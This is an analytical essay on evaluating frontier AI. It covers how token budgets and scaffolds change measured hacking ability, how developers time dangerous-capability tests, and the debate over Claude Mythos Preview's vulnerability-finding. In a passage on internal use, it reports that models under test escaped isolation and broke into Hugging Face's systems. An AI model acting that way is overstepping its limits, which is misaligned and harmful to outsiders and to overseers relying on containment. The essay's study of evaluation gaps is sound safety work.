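The runs were cheap. At the 50-million-token limit, an attempt cost AISI about $10 on average and never more than $60. Most of Irregular's attempts cost $20 or less, and a few approached $100. At AISI's average, five attempts at each of 70 tasks would cost about $3,500 per model, a small amount compared with the cost of training one. The total rises when testers have many models, many suites and harder tasks, but an attacker with one target doesn't have those extra costs.

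In July 2026 AISI published *More compute, more capability*, which expresses the effect as time horizons at an 80% success rate. For one recent model, the horizon on hacking tasks rose from about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens to about 4 hours with 50 million. For the best models available, the estimate rose from roughly 2 hours to 14. AISI had used the 2.5-million-token limit in its earlier estimates of how fast hacking ability was growing, though it noted at the time that the limit might understate what models could do. A competent and well-funded team had therefore been measuring about a seventh of the horizon that its own tasks and models could show.

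The token budget also changed the apparent speed of progress. For models released over the past year, the fitted trend was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. If horizons seemed to double every four months at the small budget, they would seem to double every two and a half months at the large one. The trend is steeper because newer models gain more from extra tokens. They solve harder tasks, succeed on them more consistently, and sometimes need fewer tokens for the same task. However, newer models did worse than their predecessors on 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite.

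A budget chosen for last year's models is therefore likely to be too small for this year's. A technique that failed on an old model is worth retrying on a new one for the same reason. The blogger joelbkr makes a similar complaint about public benchmarks in *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher If You Let The AIs Use Adequate Labor*. On WeirdML, a set of machine-learning problems, each task would take a person a few hours and cost hundreds of dollars in labour, but agents spend at most a few dollars per run.

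### Why long tasks run out of tokens first

For 78 of its hacking tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks, AISI compared the fewest tokens any agent had needed with the time a skilled person would take. The number of tokens rose as a power of the human time, with an exponent between about 0.7 and 1.0, so a task that takes a person ten times as long needs about five to ten times as many tokens. AISI's rule of thumb of thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week is steeper than this fit and can only be approximate.

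A fixed token limit cuts off the longest tasks first. No model that AISI tested could finish a simulated 32-step network attack, which would take an expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens.

*Distinguish between inference scaling and larger tasks use*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that much of this comes from larger tasks taking more work, as they do for people, rather than from letting a model think longer. Up to a point, the agent's cost stays at a constant fraction of the human's. On this reading, a tester who stops an agent at 2.5 million tokens hasn't given it enough time to do the larger tasks.

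The comparison fits only part of AISI's result. With 20 times the token budget, the horizon at the frontier grew sevenfold. If tokens had been the only obstacle, the models should have managed tasks at least 20 times as long. Longer tasks are presumably harder in other ways, for instance because one early mistake can spoil everything that follows.

### What each doubling buys, and where the pattern fails

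AISI found that each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate on its hacking tasks. To show what this could mean for a release decision, it gave the hypothetical example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million.

Going from 2 to 50 million is a 25-fold increase, or log₂ 25 ≈ 4.64 doublings. The gain is 25 points, which makes about 5.4 points per doubling. For a budget of B million tokens, the predicted success rate in per cent is

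P(B) = 5 + 5.4 × log₂(B / 2).

At 10 million tokens this gives about 17.5%. If the developer had set its danger level at 20%, the model would have scored below it in a test with 10 million tokens and well above it for an attacker with 50 million. Reaching 50% would take about 660 million tokens, which would cost about $800 even at the highest price AISI paid per run.

This last step assumes that the line continues, but it can't do so indefinitely, because the formula gives a negative success rate below about 1 million tokens and a rate above 100% at large enough budgets. In practice, curves usually bend much earlier. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, an analysis from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), found that performance levelled off at some budget for models from every release period it examined, although the useful budget grew over time.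 It also found that models trained with more compute did better at any given budget. Making up for a tenfold cut in training compute took about 25 times as much compute at test time.

*When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang and colleagues, 2026) examines how the gains shrink. Liu and colleagues ran four agents, including Claude Code and Codex, for up to 100 million tokens on 14 open-ended problems, such as packing shapes into a small space or speeding up a program. Each solution gets a score rather than a pass or fail. Scores on different problems aren't comparable, so they converted them into Elo ratings, as in chess, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one.

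Their yardstick was the simplest possible strategy, which is to start afresh each time and keep the best result. If one group of attempts has n members and another has m, all independent and equally good on average, the odds that the best attempt is in the first group are n to m. The first group's lead is then

400 × log₁₀(n / m),

so ten times as many fresh attempts always add 400 points. Several agents at first improved faster than this, because they could build on what they had already tried. Later they fell behind it. At the largest budgets, when all the problems were taken together, every agent would have gained more by starting again than by carrying on. The best human contestants in one programming competition kept improving for days and overtook the agents.

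A tester who puts the whole budget into one long run can still underestimate what a model can do. On one packing problem, three sessions that shared 100 million tokens beat a single long session by 264 points, equivalent to winning about 82% of comparisons. They beat ten short sessions by even more, so splitting the budget too finely also hurt performance.

The same trade-off applies to AISI's illustration. Fifty million tokens would cover 25 attempts of 2 million each. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 72% of the time, far more often than the single long attempt. But a 5% average may also mean that the model always solves one task in twenty and never solves the others within 2 million tokens, in which case extra short attempts would add nothing.

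Real suites seem to be closer to this second case. In *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues broke down AISI's kind of curve by task. The number of tokens a model needs for a given task varies little from run to run on a logarithmic scale, so the chance of success on that task rises within a fairly narrow range of budgets. The overall line is smooth because it combines many tasks with different ranges. Extending it assumes that more tasks become solvable just beyond the tested budget, at the same spacing as before. Nobody can know this without running those tasks, and Jorgensen and colleagues found it hard to predict which additional tasks a new model will solve.

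Twenty runs that stopped at 1 million tokens were enough to distinguish one generation of models from the next, whereas the full evaluation took five runs of up to 50 million tokens on each of 107 tasks. A developer could use short runs to see that a new model is stronger, but would still need long runs to find out what it can do.

### GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses

A scaffold can hold a model back even when the budget is generous. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games in which the player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, tested GPT-6 Astra in two scaffolds, or harnesses, and published the results in September 2026 in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. These are some of them, on games that the foundation does not publish, with costs rounded to the nearest thousand dollars:

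| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | Provider Adapter harness | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,000 | 98.6% | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | $41,000 | 99.9% | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,000 | 98.0% | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | $50,000 | 96.7% | $23,000 |

In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness keeps the model's private reasoning between requests and compacts the record when it grows long. With these two features and reasoning effort set to none, Astra did better than it did without them at maximum effort, and the runs cost less.

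OpenAI had described the mechanism in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The low scores of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, puzzled OpenAI's staff, so they read through its games. After each move, the harness threw away the model's reasoning, so the model had to work out the game again from a list of past moves and brief notes. When the record grew too long, the harness also deleted the oldest moves. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the old moves raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output tokens.

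ARC Prize considers the Standard figure the right one for comparing models from different companies, because every model gets the same minimal interface. The Provider Adapter figure shows how well a model does with the features its developer built for it. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% in that harness, so the new model accounts for a gain of 55 points with the harness held constant, and the change of harness accounts for another 37. One can't tell how much of the 37 depends on having the newer model without Sol's score on the same games in the Provider Adapter harness, and OpenAI's 38.3% is for different games.

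Someone judging what the public can do with Astra needs the Provider Adapter figure, since OpenAI uses both features in ChatGPT and Codex. The larger score came from settings that ordinary customers already had, but an outside tester with a generic scaffold could easily have run the test without them. OpenAI says it had seen this problem before, when a scaffold that dropped the model's reasoning led to a low public score. However, ARC Prize chose its minimal harness deliberately, and puzzle games don't test dangerous abilities. The 37-point gap here doesn't imply an equally large gap in a hacking test whose scaffold already uses compaction, as AISI's does.

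### Which kinds of task leave the largest gap

AISI's fullest comparison across subjects is by McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They ran six models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks outside hacking, with the same simple scaffold throughout. A model could submit as many as 999 answers. In half of the runs it learned whether each answer was right, and in the other half it learned only that the answer had been saved. The last column of the table gives the average gain beyond the largest budget that testers typically use:

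| Benchmark | Kind of work | Typical budget, in tokens | Budget in the study | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions, without tools | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics, with code | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Tasks on a computer's command line | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
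| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

Token budgets matter in software too, despite the small gains there. AISI reports that raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. Testers in this field already use large budgets, so they get most of that improvement. METR had started from a budget of 8 million, which helps explain why extra tokens made so little difference to Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because the study used only 12 problems, so each one changes the score by more than 8 percentage points.

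On HealthBench, by contrast, all six models levelled off within a small budget. AISI's explanation is that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program or trying out an exploit, and help little when feedback is weak or missing. A program that fails can return an error message for the agent to act on, but writing medical advice produces no such signal.

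A small programming experiment in *Interaction Scaling* (2026) supports this. Claude Sonnet 4 attempted 15 hard tasks under tight token limits. With 5,000 tokens, it passed 73% when it only reasoned, 78% when it made several separate attempts, and 93% when it could revise its code in a loop using feedback. With 1,000 tokens, the loop did worse than separate attempts, presumably because the model had no room to act on the feedback.

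A model has much less to check its answers against when it organises information. On *InfoOrgBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can arrange scattered material into a coherent hierarchy, GPT-5.6 Terra did no better with higher reasoning effort, and combining three runs by majority vote added only half a point. Using the reference answer to choose the best of the three runs would have added 4.5 points, which shows that the agent sometimes produced better answers but couldn't identify them.

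The rule has exceptions. On Humanity's Last Exam, the models had no tools, yet the larger budget raised their scores by 8.3 points without feedback on whether their answers were right, and by 15.5 points with it. Part of the 8.3 comes from the scoring, which counted a question as solved if any of the submitted answers was correct. A user without the answer key would have to guess which answer was right. On HealthBench, splitting the same tokens among ten separate attempts raised the share of conversations with at least one good answer from 50% to 78%, so the models could do better than a single long attempt suggested. McFadyen and colleagues report that in a small pilot, another model could recover much of such gains on some benchmarks by picking the best answer.

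Good feedback doesn't guarantee a gain either, because the model has to be able to use it, and newer models are better at this. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) found that one unnamed model often reached its budget limit on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, but hardly improved with larger budgets.

Of the dangerous abilities that developers test for, hacking is the one where a competent team is most likely to stop testing too early. An attacker can see whether an exploit has worked, the tasks are long, and all ten models on AISI's main hacking suite were still improving at 50 million tokens. Extra tokens alone probably improve a model's help with biological weapons less, because the model can't see what happens in the laboratory. None of these studies tested that, though, and a person who carries out the steps and reports the results would supply the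 missing feedback.

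## Whether tests timed to training runs catch sudden new abilities

Outsiders can't use a new model until its developer releases it or someone steals it. In the meantime the developer can test it, which seems to offer a defence even against abilities that arrive without warning. The argument has four steps:

1. A larger training run produces a new model.
2. The developer can test that model before anyone outside the company uses it.
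3. If the run brought a new ability, the model already has it by then, so a thorough test should reveal it, even if smaller models showed no sign of it.
4. The ability can therefore surprise people after release only if the developer skipped the test, ran it at the wrong time, or didn't test for that ability.

The third step doesn't require anyone to have predicted the ability. GPT-3's jump in three-digit addition was hard to predict from the smaller versions, but anyone who tested the largest version on addition problems would have noticed it.

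Barnett and Thiergart are sceptical about much of what developers hope to learn from such tests, but they accept this argument for misuse by people. They say sufficiently thorough tests could detect even sudden dangerous abilities, and the developer could then add safeguards or withhold the model. They don't accept the argument for a model that acts against its developer's wishes, because such a model could do harm during training or internal use.

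They also give an example of an ability that better-timed tests wouldn't catch. A language model that had also learned from genetic data might spot biological threats that people would miss, and nobody would have written a test for them. Most of the other ways the argument can fail depend on when the developer tests, which copy of the model it tests, and how hard the tests are.

### How quickly a model outgrows its last test

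Thorough tests take time, so companies need a rule for when to repeat them. METR compared the safety policies of 12 companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, and nine of the policies addressed how often to test.

Some earlier policies timed tests by effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), a model needed a full assessment if automated tests put its effective compute at four or more times that of the last fully assessed model. It also needed one if six months of improvements in fine-tuning and other elicitation methods had accumulated. Anthropic used calendar time for these improvements because it had no more precise measure.

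How long a fourfold step takes depends on how fast effective compute is growing. Suppose training compute grows 5 times a year and better algorithms add a factor of 3, so that effective compute grows 15 times a year. If g is the yearly growth factor, the time needed to grow by a factor of k is

t = 12 × ln k / ln g months.

For k = 4 and g = 15, the step takes about 6.1 months. If algorithms add a factor of 6, g is 30 and the step takes about 4.9 months. The table also includes sixfold steps and two other growth rates, taken from an illustration in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). There, compute and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a year, for ninefold growth, and doubling the rate of progress would mean 81-fold growth.

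| Yearly growth in effective compute | Months for a fourfold step | Months for a sixfold step |
|---|---|---|
| 9 times | 7.6 | 9.8 |
| 15 times | 6.1 | 7.9 |
| 30 times | 4.9 | 6.3 |
| 81 times | 3.8 | 4.9 |

If tests are six months apart, growth of 15 times a year therefore produces about a fourfold increase between tests, while growth of 81 times a year produces a ninefold increase. If AI systems speed up AI research, a testing schedule that was adequate before will allow larger increases between tests.

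Compute also accumulates less evenly at a single company than these averages suggest. Suppose a 100-day training run uses ten times the compute of the company's previous model, at a steady rate and with the same algorithms. The run matches the previous model's total on day 10 and reaches four times that total on day 40. This fourfold step takes 30 days, far less than the six months in the table. If the company tests the model on day 40 and again at the end, it won't notice an ability that appears on day 45 until day 100, 55 days later.

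Testing at every fourfold increase in training compute would at least have narrowed the gaps between points on the original emergence curves. The largest GPT-3 model used about 13 times as much training compute as the 13-billion-parameter version, so there would have been a test somewhere between them. That test might have shown the start of the rise in performance, or nothing if the rise was steep enough.

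### Alarms set below the danger level

A company that tests its models at intervals can try to set its warning threshold low enough to cover the gap until the next test. Google DeepMind took this approach in the first version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, which it has since revised three times. The company aimed to test its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. It planned to design "early warning evaluations" that a model would pass before it came within one such interval of a dangerous level of capability.

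Suppose models are tested at every sixfold increase in effective compute, and a dangerous ability appears at 60 units. The warning tests must trigger at 10 units or less. A model tested at 9.9 units, just below the trigger, will have reached 59.4 by the next test, which is still below the danger level. If the tests triggered only at 20 units, a model tested at 19 could reach 114 before the next test.

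Nobody knows in advance that the figure is 60, so the tests have to look for a weaker, related ability that appears well before the dangerous one. Barnett and Thiergart point out that the gap between the two may be smaller than expected, so that the dangerous ability arrives before the next scheduled test. The two abilities may also arrive together because the same improvement produces both. More frequent tests help if the gap is small, but they can't give early warning if there is no gap.

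Anthropic ran into both the practical and the theoretical problem. In an October 2024 review, included in its policy history (Anthropic, 2026), the company reported finishing its latest tests three days after a three-month deadline. It said the delay had allowed better elicitation, and it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. In one area of risk, its tests had not been explicitly designed to provide the sixfold buffer its policy called for. Anthropic said its techniques couldn't predict such a buffer confidently, so it had relied on observation and rough estimates. It considered the risk small because abilities were improving fairly smoothly at the time, but acknowledged that it might need quantitative predictions later.

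The change in testing interval shows that testing more often can leave staff less time to test thoroughly. A hurried test every three months may miss abilities that a careful test every six months would find, but the careful test may find them too late.

### The triggers in force now

Both companies have since moved away from fixed multiples of compute:

| Policy | What triggers an assessment |
|---|---|
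| Google DeepMind, 2024 | Every sixfold increase in effective compute, and every three months of fine-tuning progress |
| Google DeepMind, 2026 | The first external release of a new frontier model, and later versions if a material gain could undermine the case that the risk is acceptable |
| Anthropic, 2025 | A fourfold increase in effective compute, or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and elicitation methods |
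| Anthropic, 2026 | A risk report every three to six months, with separate analyses for certain more capable or riskier models |

The current version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is stricter in one respect. A new frontier model needs a full assessment before its first external release, however little compute separates it from the last one. Low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers, are exempt. Under Anthropic's 2025 rule, a model below the fourfold step and the six-month limit needed no further testing unless the official responsible for the policy asked for it, so a sudden ability in a model with three times the effective compute could have gone undetected.

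Anthropic now publishes its risk reports on a separate schedule from its model releases. It adds an analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose relevant risks it has already analysed publicly. These are minimum requirements for what Anthropic publishes, and it may well test more often.

The new triggers are less likely to force a test in the middle of a long training run. They also use words such as "material" and "significantly", so the company decides whether a change is large enough. Outsiders will find that decision harder to check than a missed three-month deadline. The old multiples required judgement too, since effective compute is an estimate, but the company had a specific number to defend.

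### Use inside the company before release

Testing a model before release guards against misuse by the public, but developers use their own models before then, often on sensitive work. According to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude wrote over 80% of its internal code. OpenAI said that the share of its computing power used to write internal AI code had grown a hundredfold in six months.

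A model can pose risks long before its release date. A malicious employee could misuse a version without safeguards, or an intruder could steal it. The model could also damage the research it was helping with, for example by altering results or steering researchers towards dead ends, and staff might not notice.

Testing a model can itself cause harm, as it did at OpenAI in July 2026. In a test of hacking ability, OpenAI ran versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable pre-release model without their usual safeguards. The models escaped an isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI (2026) said that no model it planned to release soon had taken part in the break-in, so a rule that applied only to release would not have prevented it.

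The incident happened because the test environment could not contain the models. It doesn't show that the testers had failed to look for an ability, since they were testing for hacking. But the second step of the argument assumes that a developer can safely find out what a model can do before outsiders encounter it, and in this case the test itself harmed outsiders.

OpenAI later acknowledged that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Anthropic and Meta also said their models had broken into real systems during pre-release testing.

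A developer has to run a model to test it, so some internal use must come before any test results. But the developer can decide how much access to give the model. Early tests can run on a machine that can't reach outside systems, with no valuable credentials given to the model. The developer can grant more access after seeing the results, and give the model to the rest of its staff last.

Current policies require less than this. For misuse risks such as hacking, Google DeepMind requires an assessment of deployment safeguards only before external release, although its framework's rules on securing the model's weights still apply. The requirement also covers high-risk internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research. Anthropic commits to publishing an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model's risks from misalignment or automated research significantly exceed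 those it has already analysed in public. That determination may come some time after staff start using the model.

The law adds little. Transformer reports that California's SB 53, the only one of three state laws that was then in effect, requires large developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use and to report on these risks to a state office every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The law sets no minimum standard for their precautions, and developers can file the reports privately. One commentator Transformer quotes thought the Hugging Face break-in would not have been a reportable incident under any of the three laws.

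### Changes after the last test

A developer can keep changing a model after sending a copy to testers. AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview before Anthropic deployed it and later received a newer checkpoint, a copy saved at another point in the model's development. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the newer checkpoint was the first model to complete both of the institute's cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks for a model to attack. It completed one range in 6 of 10 attempts and the other, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10.

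AISI concludes that later versions of the same model can meaningfully change the institute's estimates, even without a new model release. With so few attempts, some of the apparent improvement could be luck. A model with a 10% chance of completing a cyber range would fail ten times in a row about 35% of the time. But AISI reports that the newer version did better on its hacking tests in general.

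Post-training can make a much larger difference than this, as it did for GPT-4 in METR's experiment. Someone who tested only the raw model, without trying to compensate for the missing post-training, would have had a poor idea of what the released model could do.

Repeating every test on every checkpoint is rarely practical, so Google DeepMind runs a quicker check on various checkpoints when a post-training run ends. The check covers the model's origins, size and results on general benchmarks, and may include shorter versions of the dangerous-capability tests. If the new version seems materially more capable, the company decides whether to run a full assessment.

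General benchmarks are poor at detecting sudden abilities because an average can hide a large change in one skill. The short dangerous-capability tests are more useful for this purpose, but the framework makes them optional. A developer could run a small, fixed set of them on every serious candidate for release, then repeat the full tests on the version it intends to release.

### When the tests become too easy

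Even a well-timed test can't show a jump if the previous model already scored close to the maximum. AISI had this problem with its main suite of hacking tasks. Six of them take an expert at least eight hours, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 completed five on every attempt under the same limit, and the sixth after AISI removed the limit.

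AISI kept the limit even though it understated what the models could do, partly because without it the models succeed so often that their time horizons cannot be calculated. Testers can ease this conflict by reporting two results, one under the old limit to show the trend and one under a generous limit to inform release decisions. The second result still requires tasks that some models fail.

A saturated test is still useful if a perfect score means that a model has reached a capability threshold, because the developer then knows to apply the safeguards for that threshold. But the score can't show whether the model has also reached a higher threshold. If the hardest task takes an expert 12 hours, a model that can manage only 12-hour tasks may get the same score as one that can manage tasks lasting several weeks.

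Developers then have to rely more on opinion. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it had to judge whether the model could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at the company, which was one of its capability thresholds. Anthropic judged that the model could not, but said that ruling out this ability with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It also published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work, to avoid relying on the capability judgement alone.

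Harder tests take a long time to build, especially when testers want to compare models with people. AISI had timed human experts on just over a third of its hacking tasks and had to estimate how long the rest would take. It is now developing new ranges and adding active defences to make the simulated attacks more realistic. Testers need to begin this work while the best models still fail some of the existing tasks. If the harder tests are ready only after models pass all the existing ones, testers can't use them to tell when the jump occurred.

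### How much warning forecasts can give

If a company could predict when a dangerous ability would appear, it could schedule its tests accordingly. But forecasts can go out of date quickly, as AISI's estimates of progress in hacking suggest. In November 2025, the institute estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends.

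The November estimate implies that the horizon grows by a factor of about 1.7 in six months and 2.8 in a year, while the February estimate implies factors of about 2.4 and 5.9. Someone planning a year ahead with the November estimate would therefore have expected less than half the horizon that the February estimate implied. The error would have been larger for models that outpaced both estimates.

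The February estimate had seemed fairly stable, since leaving out any single model kept it between 4.1 and 5.0 months, but it was not a good guide to the next two models. AISI says that its fitted curve is neither a prediction nor a fixed law, and that the two new models may be an isolated break from the trend.

Forecasting a particular ability is harder than extrapolating average performance. To predict what larger models will do, a developer might fit a curve to the results of smaller ones or fine-tune small models on the task. But Wei and colleagues couldn't predict from early signs of progress in small models at what scale the scores would rise. Instruction tuning that helped large models also made small ones worse, so a small model's failure after fine-tuning may be weak evidence about what a larger one can do.

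Barnett and Thiergart concluded in 2024 that tests of current models could not reliably predict the specific abilities of future ones. They added that a breakthrough in training, or even a better elicitation method, could make abilities appear in an unexpected order. Newer forecasting methods may do better, but AISI's experience in 2026 is a reason not to trust one until it has a record of successful predictions.

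Poor forecasts can still be useful if developers use them only to decide when to test. If a forecast predicts a dangerous ability too early, the developer runs an unnecessary test. But a developer that skips a test because of a forecast that predicts the ability too late could end up with a dangerous model that nobody has checked.

### Setting the date of the next test

A developer can build the uncertainty of a forecast into the schedule. Suppose forecasters expect a dangerous ability at D times the current effective compute, and their estimate could be too high by a factor of u. The ability might then appear at D/u, so the next full test should come no later than

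t = 12 × ln(D/u) / ln g months.

The less reliable the forecast, the earlier the developer should test. If D is 8 and effective compute grows 15-fold a year, the test is due in about six months with an error factor of 2 and in about three months with an error factor of 4. If the error factor is 8 or more, the developer should test now.

In the 100-day run described above, if the same forecast had an error factor of 2, the developer would need to run a full test on day 40, when the model reaches four times its predecessor's compute. After that, the developer could run a short set of dangerous-capability tests each time total compute grew by a quarter, on about days 50, 63, 78 and 98. A clear rise in any score would trigger another full test. Checks this frequent are practical only if they are short, and short tests can usually show that a model has become stronger, even if they can't show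 how much it can do.

The test team would fully test each copy of the model before other staff could use it, and would repeat the full test if post-training changed that copy. The suite should include tasks that the previous model failed even with a large token budget, since a sudden improvement would show up on those tasks.

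## Claude Mythos Preview: what came with the new model and what older models could already do

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that could find unknown flaws in widely used software and write exploits (programs that use a flaw to attack a system). Within days, a security company replied that small, cheap models could find some of the same flaws. Anthropic had also been selling Claude Opus 4.6 for two months. If the sceptics were right, the new model had added little danger, and people had underestimated what the public could already do with the old ones.

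Much of the argument conflated tasks that differ greatly in difficulty. A model may spot a flaw when given the page of code that contains it, but fail to find the same flaw among thousands of files. It may also find a flaw but be unable to exploit it.

### What Anthropic reported

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, write that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model to have its cybersecurity abilities. They attribute the abilities to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently. Those improvements could come from a larger pretraining run, better post-training, or both. The case can therefore show that an ability came with a new model, but not that scale produced it.

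Anthropic's clearest comparison used a set of flaws that Opus 4.6 had found in the part of the Firefox web browser that runs programs embedded in web pages. When Anthropic asked Opus 4.6 to turn the flaws into working exploits, it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times in the same experiment and got partway on 29 more attempts. The test left out the browser's sandbox, a barrier that confines a compromised page, so these exploits fell short of a full break-in.

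Anthropic also runs its models on about 1,000 open-source projects, with one run at each of roughly 7,000 places where data enters a program. It grades the worst crash from tier 1, a basic crash, to tier 5, complete control over what the program does next:

| Severity of crash | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1 and 2 | about 250 to 275 | 595 |
| Tiers 3 and 4 | 1 | a handful |
| Tier 5 | none | 10 |

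Anthropic searched for unknown flaws with the same simple scaffold it had used in its earlier work. Mythos Preview ran in Claude Code, on an isolated machine, with a one-paragraph request to find a flaw. It first ranked the files by how likely they were to contain one. Separate copies then worked through the files, and a final copy checked their reports. In the earlier notation, m changed while e stayed about the same, so better elicitation is unlikely to explain Anthropic's results. However, a simple scaffold may hold an older model back more than a newer one if the older model needs more guidance.

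Anthropic discovered all this before any general release, and restricted access. By early May it had given access to only about 40 organisations, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). Safety may not have been the only reason, since The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic was also waiting until it had enough computing capacity to serve customers. Either way, the announcement surprised outsiders but did not contradict a test that Anthropic had relied on to release a model.

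Outsiders could check very few of the potential flaws at the time, because software maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of them and Anthropic would not describe the rest. Human contractors did review 198 of the reports, and gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of them.

### Finding a flaw once someone points to the code

The best-known reply came from AISLE, a company that sells an AI system for finding and fixing software flaws. Stanislav Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* describes how AISLE gave eight models the function containing one of Anthropic's showcase flaws, a 17-year-old error in the FreeBSD operating system. All eight spotted the error, including one that uses only 3.6 billion of its parameters at a time and costs 11 cents per million tokens.

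AISLE also tested the models on a subtler flaw, which had remained for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Only one of the eight models recovered the full flaw, and it was also small, with 5.1 billion active parameters. Fort, who founded AISLE, concludes that ability in this field does not rise smoothly with model size, and that the system around a model matters more than the model. AISLE has a commercial interest in that conclusion.

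The models had a much easier job than Mythos Preview because AISLE had already picked out the right function, explained what it did and, in some prompts, hinted at the kind of error to look for. Fort acknowledges this and argues that a good scaffold would narrow the search in the same way.

After AISLE published its results, a reader found that one of the small models also reported a flaw in the repaired FreeBSD function. AISLE then ran seven of the models on the repaired version, most of them three times, and they correctly called it safe in only 6 of 19 runs. Four of the seven reported a flaw in every run on both the original and the repaired code. Their answers about the original code still had some value because they described the real error, but nobody could tell from a warning alone whether the code was safe.

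Semgrep, another seller of code-scanning software, got similar results with less help in the prompt. Its *Needles and haystacks* (2026) reports that Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each recognised the FreeBSD flaw in all eight attempts when given only the relevant function. On the OpenBSD function, Opus 4.6 identified at least two of the flaw's three components every time, but all three only once. Gemini missed the flaw every time.

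Older models could therefore already do much of this first task, and even small models could do it for a flaw as simple as FreeBSD's. Evaluators who never showed these models the right piece of code would have underestimated them. Most of the small models failed on the OpenBSD flaw even with hints, so the model still matters when the reasoning is hard.

### Searching a whole codebase

A scanner has to read all of a program's code, and nearly all of it is sound. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, five of them flawed, and a model flags all five along with 10% of the sound ones. That produces about 1,000 false alarms, so only about one report in 200 is real. At a 1% false-alarm rate, about one in 21 is real. AISLE's figure of 6 in 19 can't supply the false-alarm rate here, because a freshly repaired function looks more suspicious than ordinary code, but it shows why spotting a known flaw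 is weak evidence that a model can search a whole program for flaws.

When Semgrep gave five models the whole file instead of just the function, none reliably found either flaw. Opus 4.6 missed the OpenBSD flaw in all eight attempts. That is a small sample, but the contrast with the single-function test is large.

Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* reports that Opus 4.6 found the same OpenBSD flaw in all three attempts. Vidoc used an open-source coding agent and had the model divide the file into chunks. A separate copy then examined each chunk and could consult other files. With this method, both Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 found the FreeBSD flaw and one in Botan, a cryptography library, in every attempt. GPT-5.4 never found the OpenBSD flaw, and both models had only partial success on two other flaws.

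Opus 4.6 thus went from no successes in eight attempts to three in three on one flaw, apparently because its work was better organised. This is an elicitation gap, although the two companies scored their results differently. Semgrep counted a miss when the model's main finding concerned a different function. Vidoc's method reviews each chunk separately, so a real flaw doesn't compete with a more eye-catching suspicion elsewhere in the file.

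Anthropic's scaffold told each copy of Mythos Preview to concentrate on one file, so by naming the target file in advance, Vidoc mainly avoided the expense of going through all the others. That expense need not be prohibitive. Vidoc spent less than $30 per file, so a thousand files would cost at most $30,000, and Anthropic's thousand runs on OpenBSD cost just under $20,000. The more serious omission is that Vidoc, which also sells a security product, reports whether the models found the known flaws but not how many false alarms they raised.

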